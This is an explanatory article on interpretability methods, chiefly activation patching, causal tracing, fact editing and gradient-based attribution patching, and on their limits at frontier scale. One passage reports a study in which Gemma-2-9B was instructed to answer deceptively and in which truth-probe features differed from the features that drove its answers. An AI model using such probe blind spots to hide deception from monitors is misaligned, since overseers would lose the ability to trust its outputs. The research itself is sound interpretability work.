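# Activation patching and feature tracing in language models, and their limits at frontier scale

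## What these methods look at inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each entry in a fixed vocabulary of words and word fragments is to come next. Its developers write the training procedure, but the model's computation comes out of training, and nobody can simply read it off the millions or billions of learned numbers, called parameters or weights, that make up the finished model. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out this computation by studying the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes at each point inside the network while processing a given text.

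Activation patching and feature tracing are two of the field's main methods. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on two texts, copies an activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. In feature tracing, the researcher first splits the activations into learned units with meanings people can understand, then follows their influence from the prompt to the answer. Both methods depend on how information travels through a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

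### One prompt through a transformer

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) used the prompt "The nurse said that" to study gender bias in language models, chiefly OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). The model gave "she" a probability of 22.4% as the next word and "he" 3.1%. When "man" replaced "nurse", "he" rose to 31.5% and "she" fell to 2.4%. The computation inside the model turned a one-word change in the input into a large change in the prediction.

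The model first splits the text into tokens, the words and word fragments of its vocabulary. Here each of the four words can count as one token. For each token, the model looks up a list of numbers (768 of them in the smallest GPT-2) and adds numbers that mark the token's position. The result starts that position's residual stream, a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to.

Each layer adds to the stream twice. The first addition comes from the attention heads, which move information between positions. At the position of "that", a head compares a "query" computed there with a "key" computed at each position so far, and this gives each of those positions a weight. The weights sum to one. The head uses them to mix what the streams at those positions hold, and adds the result to the stream at "that". Information about the nurse can reach the last position, where the model makes its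 prediction, only through attention.

The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on every position separately. It expands the stream's numbers into a longer list, puts each entry of that list through a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the stream's width. With h for the stream as it enters a layer, the whole layer is

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

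where Attn(h) is the sum of all the heads' outputs and h″ goes on to the next layer.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at "that" by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so probabilities of 22.4% for "she" and 3.1% for "he" mean that the logit for "she" was about 2.0 higher than the logit for "he". In the version with "man", the logit for "she" was about 2.6 lower than the logit for "he".

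Since the stream is a sum, the logits are a sum too. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write them as one term per attention head, one per MLP and one for the original token, so a researcher can measure how much a single head contributed directly to the logit for "she". Transformers also rescale the stream by a factor that depends on everything in it, and the sum is exact only while that factor stays fixed. These terms also leave out indirect influence. A head in layer 3 may add nothing useful to the logits directly but still matter a great deal, because an MLP in layer 8 responds to the head's output.

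### Information that is present and information that the model uses

An older way to study activations is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from them. For example, a researcher might run thousands of sentences through the model, record the stream at layer 6, and train the probe to tell whether the subject of each sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations carry that information, but the model may not use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, observed that early work had largely assumed that the model does, and the later studies he reviewed reached conflicting conclusions.

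Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built a network small enough to check by hand that adds three numbers, i, j and k. Its three internal units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the i + j + k unit and multiplies the other two by zero, so a probe can read i + j perfectly from a unit that has no effect on the output.

Geiger and colleagues use interchange interventions to test claims about how a network computes its answer. Suppose the claim is that a network sums three numbers by adding the first two and then the third. Given 1, 2, 3, the network outputs 6. The researchers then run it on 4, 5, 6 and take the value at the location that supposedly holds the sum of the first two numbers, which should be 9. They copy that value into the run on 1, 2, 3. If the claim is right, the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. In the hand-built network, it stays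 at 6. Activation patching applies the same kind of swap to language models.

The mismatch also appears in networks that nobody designed to show it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers, image models with the same general design as language models, that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the tokens lying on the objects, yet patching those tokens no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching them flipped predictions, although probes recovered little about the count. The middle-layer result is also a problem for anyone who relies on patching alone, because a swap that changes the answer proves that a location matters, but not that it matters because it carries the count.

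### Neurons, features and circuits

Many neurons, the single numbers in the MLP's expanded list, are polysemantic, meaning that each responds strongly to several seemingly unrelated things. This makes the neuron a problematic unit to intervene on, even though it is the obvious choice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with attention heads and cites evidence that whole layers are too coarse a unit.

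A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A feature here is a direction or learned unit in the model's activity that responds to a recognisable property of the text, such as being in French. Superposition can work because most properties are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a single number stores two features, each 0 or 1, as the first minus the second. A value of 1 means the first is present, −1 means the second is, and 0 means neither is. The scheme fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0. If each appears independently in one text out of a hundred, both appear together in one out of ten thousand.

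The scheme works only if the readout treats positive and negative values separately. A linear readout, which can only multiply the number by a constant and add another constant, recovers at most half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are. Since most probes are linear, a failed probe does not prove that the information is missing.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features at right angles, one on each of two neurons. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, though the features remain at right angles. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also mention recent findings that the MLP's wide inner layer is more readable as it stands than superposition would suggest.

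Much of the field has moved from studying neurons to studying features. Researchers often learn features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Barez and colleagues say that a feature should predict a concept and that changing the feature should change the behaviour that goes with that concept, but a feature that meets one of these requirements may not meet the other.

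Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the two in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google model with 9 billion parameters. They told the model to answer deceptively about factual statements and used an established probe that predicts from activations whether a statement is true. They ranked the 16,384 features in a dictionary twice, first by how closely each feature aligns with the probe and then by how strongly it affects the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common. Removing 16 features that ranked high in both rankings flipped 13% of the answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

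This comparison favoured the shared features, because the researchers had picked them partly for their estimated effect on the answer. On statements that had played no part in the rankings, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The small overlap between the two lists does not depend on the effect's size, and is reason enough not to assume that the features a probe relies on most are the ones the model uses.

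Features and components work together, and a circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues separate two lines of work on circuits. The first looks for the heads and MLPs behind a general ability, using a set of prompts that exercise it. The second follows features through the model's handling of a single prompt. Researchers use activation patching mostly for the first and feature tracing for the second.

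Intervening on a model's internals draws heavily on causal inference, particularly causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. For example, if a drug gives patients headaches and they take aspirin, which also affects the illness, part of the drug's effect comes through the aspirin. In 2020, Vig and colleagues treated GPT-2's neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables and found that a small part of the network carried much of the model's gender bias. The same year, in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts swapped internal states in BERT, an earlier transformer. They found that, on large parts of their dataset, BERT stored the relation between two words (to dance is to move) and reversed it after "not". The interchange interventions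 of 2021 turned such swaps into a general test of whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Researchers then turned to learned features, and by mid-2024, as Barez and colleagues recount, sparse autoencoders were yielding features from models with billions of parameters.

### Mid-sized and frontier models

A mid-sized model has roughly 100 million to some tens of billions of parameters, and researchers outside the company that made it can download, run and alter it. The smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, is at the lower end. Gemma-2-9B, which Google released in 2024, is typical. Tiwari and colleagues were still working on it in September 2026, partly because a ready-made dictionary of features exists for it.

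A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models on the benchmark index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Developers usually keep the weights of frontier models private, and Krywko (2026) notes in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that the developers of the leading American systems do so. An outsider can send text to such a model and get text back, but cannot reach its activations, so only the developer and those it gives access to can use either method.

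Size is also an obstacle, even when a model's weights are public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has public weights, so in principle anyone can patch it, and Raschka puts it only 93 days behind the best closed models. But it has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 300 times as many as Gemma-2-9B. Its weight files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 after heavy compression (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*), which rules out a single machine with consumer graphics cards.

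Large models also have more parts, and some of them work differently. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in all. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model with 688 billion parameters, 61 layers of 64 heads (3,904 in all), and a residual stream 7,168 numbers wide. Its MLPs are sets of 256 "experts". The model activates eight of these for each token, plus one that all tokens share. Two prompts that differ by a single word may therefore pass through different experts, so "the MLP at layer 20" no longer refers to one fixed component.

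The attention heads described above are also becoming rare. In *attention mechanism distribution*, Raschka counts only three entries in his gallery of model designs that still rely mainly on the classic form, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) lists a component called Block Attention Residuals for Kimi K3, the base of K3.1 Pro. Its name suggests that it changes the running sum itself. If layers no longer simply add to the stream, researchers will have to rework the split of the logits into one term per component. However, a laboratory could study much of the new design on a smaller model, because K3 is essentially a scaled-up version of one with 48 billion parameters, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*.

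Some of these differences affect only how much computing power is needed. Patching 3,904 heads one at a time takes about 27 times as many runs as patching 144, and each run needs more computation, but with enough hardware the experiment is the same. Other difficulties seem harder to solve with more hardware. Barez and colleagues point out that most circuit methods explain how a model produces one particular token, and that it remains hard to summarise the computation behind behaviour that unfolds over many tokens. They regard such limits as open challenges, not fundamental barriers. Whether they are right depends on which parts of each method work on Gemma-2-9B but fail on a model like Claude Fable 5.2, why those parts fail, and which of the failures more computing power would fix.

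## Running one patching experiment

To set up an activation patching experiment, a researcher has to choose a behaviour to study, a pair of prompts, a site (a layer, attention head or MLP output at a token position) and a way to score the output. Two careful teams can study the same behaviour in the same model and disagree about where it happens because they made different choices.

Much of this section uses one example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Since John is the one giving, the next word should be "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) used sentences of this form to study the smallest GPT-2. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the average gap was 3.56.

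### Writing the two prompts

The easiest behaviours to study have a one-token answer. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the Mary and John task partly for this reason and partly because its names, places, objects and sentence patterns vary in a controlled way. Longer answers need more care. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which studies how models read numbers off bar charts, adds up the log-probabilities of every token in the answer, so that a number spanning several tokens is not scored on its first token alone.

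The clean prompt shows the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is a matched version that does not. The corrupted prompt could be "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "John". Both prompts have 14 tokens, counting the comma, so every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

Patching can only locate what differs between the two prompts. Both of these are English sentences that call for a name, so a component that detects English or predicts "some name comes next" does much the same thing in both runs, and swapping its activation changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list several corruptions for this task, which look like this when adapted to the sentence above:

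| Names in the corrupted prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | Who receives the drink, and where that name stands |
| John and Mary … Mary | Who receives the drink (the name still stands first) |
| Mary and John … Alice | The fact that one name appears twice |
| Alice and Bob … Carol | Anything that depends on the names |

The choice of what to corrupt can greatly affect the results. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted only the second "John" and missed most of the three heads that copy the right name to the output. When they corrupted the first two names instead, most versions of the experiment found all three heads. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring, because they show what information each component carries, and broad changes for confirming that a proposed circuit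 is complete.

A pair is useful only if the model behaves differently on its two prompts, because otherwise there is no lost behavior for a patch to restore. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count letters, pairs "The number of a's in apple is" with either a prompt about "ada" or one about the p's in "apple". It keeps only pairs whose clean score is more than 0.5 above the corrupted score.

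A researcher can also corrupt a prompt without rewriting it, by adding random noise to the embeddings of its key words (the lists of numbers that the model looks up for those tokens). This is convenient when no replacement phrase has the same number of tokens. But such embeddings don't occur in training, so the model's later layers may behave in ways they never would on real text. Swapping words avoids this problem because both runs use ordinary sentences.

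### Patching one site

The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the corrupted prompt and records the output. In a third run, also on the corrupted prompt, the researcher overwrites the activation at one site with the saved clean value and lets the model compute everything after that point as usual. To test another site, the researcher repeats only the third run, patching the new site instead.

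Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with coarse sites, meaning the whole residual stream at one layer and position. In the example pair, the first nine tokens, up to the comma, are the same in both prompts. A token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so these nine have the same activations in both runs, and patching them does nothing. That leaves five positions and 12 layers, or 60 patches. Testing each of GPT-2's 144 heads at the same five positions would take 720 patches.

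Coarse patches are also more likely to show an effect, because the residual stream carries the combined output of everything before it. If ten heads each contribute a little, patching any one of them may barely change the answer, while patching the stream after all ten changes it a lot. But a large effect in the stream doesn't show which component added the information. The researcher then patches single heads and MLPs where the effect appears or disappears, and perhaps neurons or learned features. Path patching is finer still. It passes the patched value to one chosen later component and leaves the others as they were, which separates direct influence from influence through intermediaries. On larger models, gradient estimates can speed up the early sweeps.

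### Scoring the result

The usual measure for this task is the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". To compare results across prompts, researchers put it on a common scale:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A score of 0 means that the patch left the corrupted behaviour unchanged, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run, and that patching one site raises it from −3 to +1.5. Then

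score = (1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

The patch has closed three quarters of the gap, and the model now assigns "Mary" the higher probability. That fraction is not the site's share of the computation, since the scores of different sites need not add up to 1. Patching the stream at the final "to" after the last layer, for example, always scores exactly 1, because the prediction depends on nothing else. Scores can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and *Inside VLM Chart Reading* reports them without clipping.

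The logit difference suits transformers because each component adds its output to the residual stream, and so adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference. It also cancels the effect of components that raise both names' logits equally. With probability, the same contribution can look negligible or decisive depending on where the model started. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 0.2% to about 1.5%, or from 30% to about 76%.

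Measuring probability can also hide components that work against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda saw this with a GPT-2 head that lowers the logit of the right name. The right name had an average probability of 3% in their corrupted runs, so a patch could lower that average by at most three percentage points. They counted a head as important if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which for a negative effect required a drop of 2.7 points. Patching this head lowered the probability by 2.2 points, so they missed it when they measured probability but found it when they measured the logit difference.

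The logit difference can also be misleading, because a patch that merely damages the model may make both names equally likely, giving a difference of 0. In the invented example, that patch would score (0 + 3) / 6 = 0.5 despite restoring nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately.

Another option is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's whole prediction with its prediction in the clean run:

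KL = Σ p_clean(t) · log( p_clean(t) / p(t) )

The sum runs over every token t in the vocabulary, and the result is 0 when the two predictions are the same. KL can reveal harmful heads because it measures any change in the prediction, but that includes changes that have nothing to do with Mary or John. Accuracy is the simplest metric, but it stays at zero when a patch moves the logit difference from −3 to −0.1. Metrics take almost no compute once the model has run, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several, and they trust the logit difference most when the results conflict.

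### Noising and denoising

The example so far used denoising, in which the researcher patches clean activations into the corrupted run. In noising, the researcher instead patches corrupted activations into the clean run. If denoising a site restores the behaviour, the clean activation there was sufficient to bring it back. If noising a site breaks the behaviour, the clean activation there was necessary to keep it.

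The same formula works for noising, but the score starts at 1 and falls as the patch does damage. Some researchers reverse the scale, so readers have to check which convention a published score follows. In *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that grade other models' answers, a noising score of 1 means the patch has removed the model's preference entirely.

The two directions often disagree, and a small network is enough to see why. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, and only C affects the output. A and B are both on in the clean run and off in the corrupted run. The logit difference is +3 when C is on and −3 when it is off (these numbers are again invented).

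| How C combines A and B | Denoising A alone | Noising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| AND: C needs both | −3 stays −3 | +3 falls to −3 |
| OR: C needs either one | −3 rises to +3 | +3 stays +3 |

In the AND arrangement, denoising A has no effect because B is still off, so a researcher who only denoises would conclude that A is irrelevant. In the OR arrangement, noising A has no effect because B is still on, so a researcher who only noises would make the same mistake. Both results also hold for B.

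Both arrangements occur in real models. An AND can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) shows that a network can compute an OR with a single ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs x and y that are each 0 or 1, the expression is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). Wang and colleagues found something close to an OR in GPT-2, where backup heads copy the right name to the output only after a researcher disables the heads that normally do so. Such backups are usually partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which they compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so removing a head that adds 2 to a logit would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

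Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, used the disagreement between noising and denoising to classify the important connections in GPT-2. They classed connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as parts of a plain sum. They then removed connections to check the labels. Removing one OR connection had little effect, while removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. On the Mary and John task, the inputs to an OR almost always came from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups. The classification is reliable only if both searches return about the same number of connections, because otherwise parts of a plain sum end up in the AND or OR group.

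Denoising can show that a component is "sufficient" to restore the answer without revealing earlier components that the model also needs. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value already reflects the head's output in the clean run. Denoising the head alone does nothing, while noising either one breaks the answer. A search for all the components the model needs should therefore use both denoising and noising.

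### Locating facts in GPT-2 XL

In the best-known use of denoising, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) studied factual recall with a method it called causal tracing. The experiment used 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) completed correctly, such as continuing "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers corrupted each prompt by adding noise to the embeddings of the subject ("The Space Needle"), with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings, and repeated this with ten samples of noise.

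The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%, a total effect that they give as 18.6 percentage points. They then restored one clean activation at a time. Restoring the stream just before the prediction helped a lot, as anyone would expect. The surprise was a second location much earlier, at the last token of the subject. Restoring the stream there at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect. (An appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0%, which would be a gain of only about 6.5 points, so the exact figure is uncertain.)

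To find which components were responsible, they restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. They then restored the residual stream while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their corrupted values. Restoring the stream at early layers no longer helped, which suggests that the early stream matters because MLPs in the middle layers take it as input.

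From this they proposed that MLPs in the middle layers look up facts about the subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers carries the result to the end of the prompt. The pattern looked similar in models with up to 20 billion parameters, but it had exceptions. In a prompt about the maker of "Windows Media Player", for example, the decisive token was "Windows".

Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with swapped words in place of noise. They built 145 pairs of prompts of equal length, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum, and patched MLPs in windows of five layers. The effect at the last subject token had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with swapped words. Across window sizes, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swapped words did.

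The results also depended on the metric. With swapped words, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect by logit difference. Patching a window of several MLPs together also exaggerated the peak. With noise and probability, as in the original experiment, it gave peaks 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the effects of patching the MLPs one by one, and single layers showed only a weak peak.

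Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal working as well as removing information, and they found some evidence for this in the Mary and John task. The heads that copy the right name normally give it an attention weight of 0.58. When a word swap makes the two names trade roles, these heads attend to the other name instead. With noise on the second "John", they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the heads that normally guide them recovered the logit difference fully after a word swap (a score of 1.04) but only about halfway after noise (0.49).

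Noise does not always produce sharper peaks than swapped inputs. On addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, swapping numbers produced peaks up to four times as sharp as those from noise. Zhang and Nanda do not dismiss the results obtained with noise as illusions. They tested only denoising, on models no larger than GPT-J. They recommend swapping words where possible, using the logit difference as the metric, and patching single layers before trying windows of layers. MLPs may still play an important part in recalling facts, but the sharp peak in the middle layers at one token depends a good deal on the noise, the metric and the windows.

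### Finding a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues also used their tracing results to choose a single MLP to edit. Their editing method, ROME, alters that MLP's weights to change a fact the model recalls, for instance so that it places the Space Needle in Paris. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that they had found where facts are stored.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked this on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, it compared the tracing effect at each layer with how well ROME could overwrite the fact at that layer. If facts are easiest to change where they are stored, editing success should rise with the tracing effect. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect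 raised this to only 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less striking than it looks, because much of the variation probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest. ROME's average success was above 96% at every other layer tested. The main result does not depend on this figure. When Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact, the layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on an artificial task built to resemble it, in which the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject.

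This refutes the assumption that the site with the largest tracing effect is the best place to edit, at least for these facts and models. It also removes much of the support that successful edits seemed to give the tracing results, since edits worked almost as well at layers with small tracing effects. It does not refute the tracing results, because patching measures which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, and an edit can succeed elsewhere by overriding that information before or after it reaches the traced site. Hase and colleagues still regard causal tracing as informative about where a model's activations contain facts. They also note that ROME works better on average at the last subject token, the position identified by tracing, than at other tokens.

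A later experiment suggests that successful edits are even weaker evidence of location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, started with 16 attention heads that an earlier method had linked to truthful answers, out of 1,024 in a 7-billion-parameter model. Simple edits to these heads made the model more truthful, while the same kind of edit to random heads did not. But when they searched for the best possible edit at each location, 16 random heads often did as well as the chosen ones. They then tried editing 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these single-head edits did as well as fine-tuning the whole model.

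Location can still help with editing if the researcher looks for something more specific than sites that change the output. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Choosing what to edit with causal tracing or similar methods often worked no better than updating the whole model, and sometimes worked worse. They then looked for the MLPs that retrieve a fact rather than those that turn it into an answer. For facts about athletes, they chose the layers where a probe's accuracy at predicting the athlete's sport rose sharply. For more varied facts, they used path patching to find MLPs that feed the components producing the answer. Edits to these MLPs held up better when the researchers rephrased the question as multiple choice, or retrained the model on half of the original facts to see whether the other half would come back.

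Whether tracing picks good layers to edit also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines LLaDA and Dream, two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of always writing from left to right. It compares average scores across groups of layers, which is a more lenient test than Hase and colleagues' comparison of individual facts. In LLaDA, the ranking of layers by tracing effect had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking by editing success. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the tracing effect had faded. Two other ways of locating the facts agreed closely with tracing in both models, so the mismatch in Dream is probably not due to faulty measurement. The researchers chose where to edit by trying the edits directly.

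## Screening many components with gradients

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass, one complete run of the model on a prompt, for every site it tests. In a small model that is affordable. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and the Mary and John prompt has 15 tokens once the researcher adds the usual marker for the start of a text. Patching every head at every position takes

144 × 15 = 2,160 forward passes

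and skipping the positions where the two prompts agree cuts this to 720. Now take an invented large model with 100 layers of 96 heads and a prompt of 10,000 tokens. The full sweep takes

100 × 96 × 10,000 = 96,000,000 forward passes

At one pass per second, that would take about three years for a single pair of prompts. There are even more neurons. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron sites in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model, on a 1,024-token prompt.

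### One gradient for every site

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, estimates all of these effects at once. Let M be the metric (the logit difference, for example), a the activation at some site in the run that the researcher wants to patch, and a′ the activation at the same site in the other run. An exact patch measures

M(a′) − M(a)

The gradient of M at a, written ∇M(a), has one entry for each number in the activation. Each entry is the rate at which M changes when that number changes slightly. If M were a straight-line function of a, the effect of the patch would be exactly

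(a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up the results. Attribution patching uses this expression as an estimate, although M is not really a straight line. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head's output has two entries, that the patch changes them by +0.5 and −1, and that the gradient is 2 and 0.5. The estimated effect is 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 0.5 = +0.5.

The method saves compute through backpropagation, which developers also use to train networks. A single backward pass starts from M, works back through the layers, and gives the gradient at every site. The researcher runs the clean prompt and the corrupted prompt once each, then does one backward pass through the run that the patch would go into (the corrupted run for denoising, the clean run for noising). A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure takes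 about as much as four, whether there are 2,160 sites or 96 million.

### From sites to connections

A high score for a head does not show which later components use its output. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to the connections between components and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). For a connection from component u to a later component v,

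score(u → v) = (u′ − u) · ∇ᵥM

where u and u′ are the earlier component's outputs in the two runs, and ∇ᵥM is the gradient of M with respect to the input of v. This works because v reads a sum, the residual stream. A small addition to that sum has the same effect on v whichever component it came from, so one gradient serves every connection that ends at v.

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small, treating each head's queries, keys and values as three separate inputs. For each pair of prompts, exact patching would need one pass per connection, while EAP still needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

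Syed and colleagues tested whether EAP could recover the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand for three tasks. Averaged over the tasks, it outperformed ACDC, an automated search that relies on exact patching. But on a task about completing Python documentation, EAP's scores for individual connections accounted for only 27% of the variation in the exact effects. EAP was still useful for narrowing the search, and running ACDC on the connections it kept gave better results than EAP alone.

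The method also fails completely with some metrics. The KL divergence from the unpatched run, for example, is at its minimum of zero before any patch, so its gradient there is zero and every connection gets a score of zero.

### Where the straight line fails

The estimate goes badly wrong when a function is saturated, meaning that it has flattened out. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At x = 6, its value is 0.9975 and its slope is 0.00247. If a patch moves x from 6 to 0, the estimated drop in value is 0.00247 × 6, or about 0.015, but the actual drop is about 0.498.

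Estimate: −6 × 0.00247 ≈ −0.015

True change: 0.5 − 0.9975 ≈ −0.50

The estimate is more than 30 times too small. In the other direction, from 0 to 6, the starting slope is 0.25, so the estimate is +1.5, which is three times too large. The estimates for noising and denoising the same site can therefore be wrong in opposite directions.

This matters particularly for attention. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key changes, the softmax that sets a head's attention weights behaves exactly like a sigmoid. If a head already gives nearly all its attention to "Mary", the gradient is close to zero, so the estimated effect of changing the key is small even when actually swapping it would move the head's attention elsewhere.

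They also describe a failure in which two effects nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron raises the logit difference by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.8 through later layers, for a total effect of +0.2 (these numbers are invented). If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimate for that part is −1.0 and the neuron's score drops to zero.

Underestimates like these do more harm than overestimates. A researcher who runs exact activation patching on the highest-scoring sites will find the overestimated ones, but will never test a site that wrongly scored zero.

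### Repairs and their costs

Integrated gradients, an older technique for finding which inputs matter to a network, averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. In the sigmoid example, averaging the slopes at 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6 gives an estimate of −0.35, much closer to the true −0.50. Hanna and colleagues combined this idea with EAP to make EAP-IG. They blend the input embeddings of the two prompts in five proportions and take the gradient in each blended run. All the connections share these runs, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP, however many connections there are. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence.

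They compared the methods by using each one's scores to build circuits for six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured faithfulness as the share of the gap between clean and corrupted performance that remains when every connection outside the circuit carries corrupted activations. On naming the country that a capital belongs to, EAP-IG scored at least 0.2 higher than EAP at every circuit size. On matching verbs to subjects, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. On the Mary and John task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8. EAP-IG's advantage seems to come from ranking the few dozen most important connections more accurately, since its estimates of the exact effects were not consistently better than EAP's.

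Kramár and colleagues made two other repairs and called the result AtP\*. To handle saturated attention, they recompute the attention weights exactly after swapping queries or keys, and use the gradient only from that point on. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. To deal with cancellation, they repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the sizes of the resulting estimates. The invented model would need 100 backward passes, or about half as many if the researcher reuses intermediate results.

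In the open model Pythia-12B, the attention repair accounted for most of the improvement on attention sites, and the repeated backward passes found the neurons that the original method had missed most badly. Cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt, so averaging over many prompts already reduces it. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP\* mainly for single pairs of prompts.

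Relevance patching needs no extra passes. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from a modified backward pass. For example, GELU, a common nonlinear function in MLPs, multiplies its input x by a factor that depends on x. An ordinary gradient accounts for changes in both x and the factor, whereas relevance patching holds the factor fixed. It also holds fixed the factor that rescales the residual stream. The researcher has to choose suitable rules for the backward pass in each architecture.

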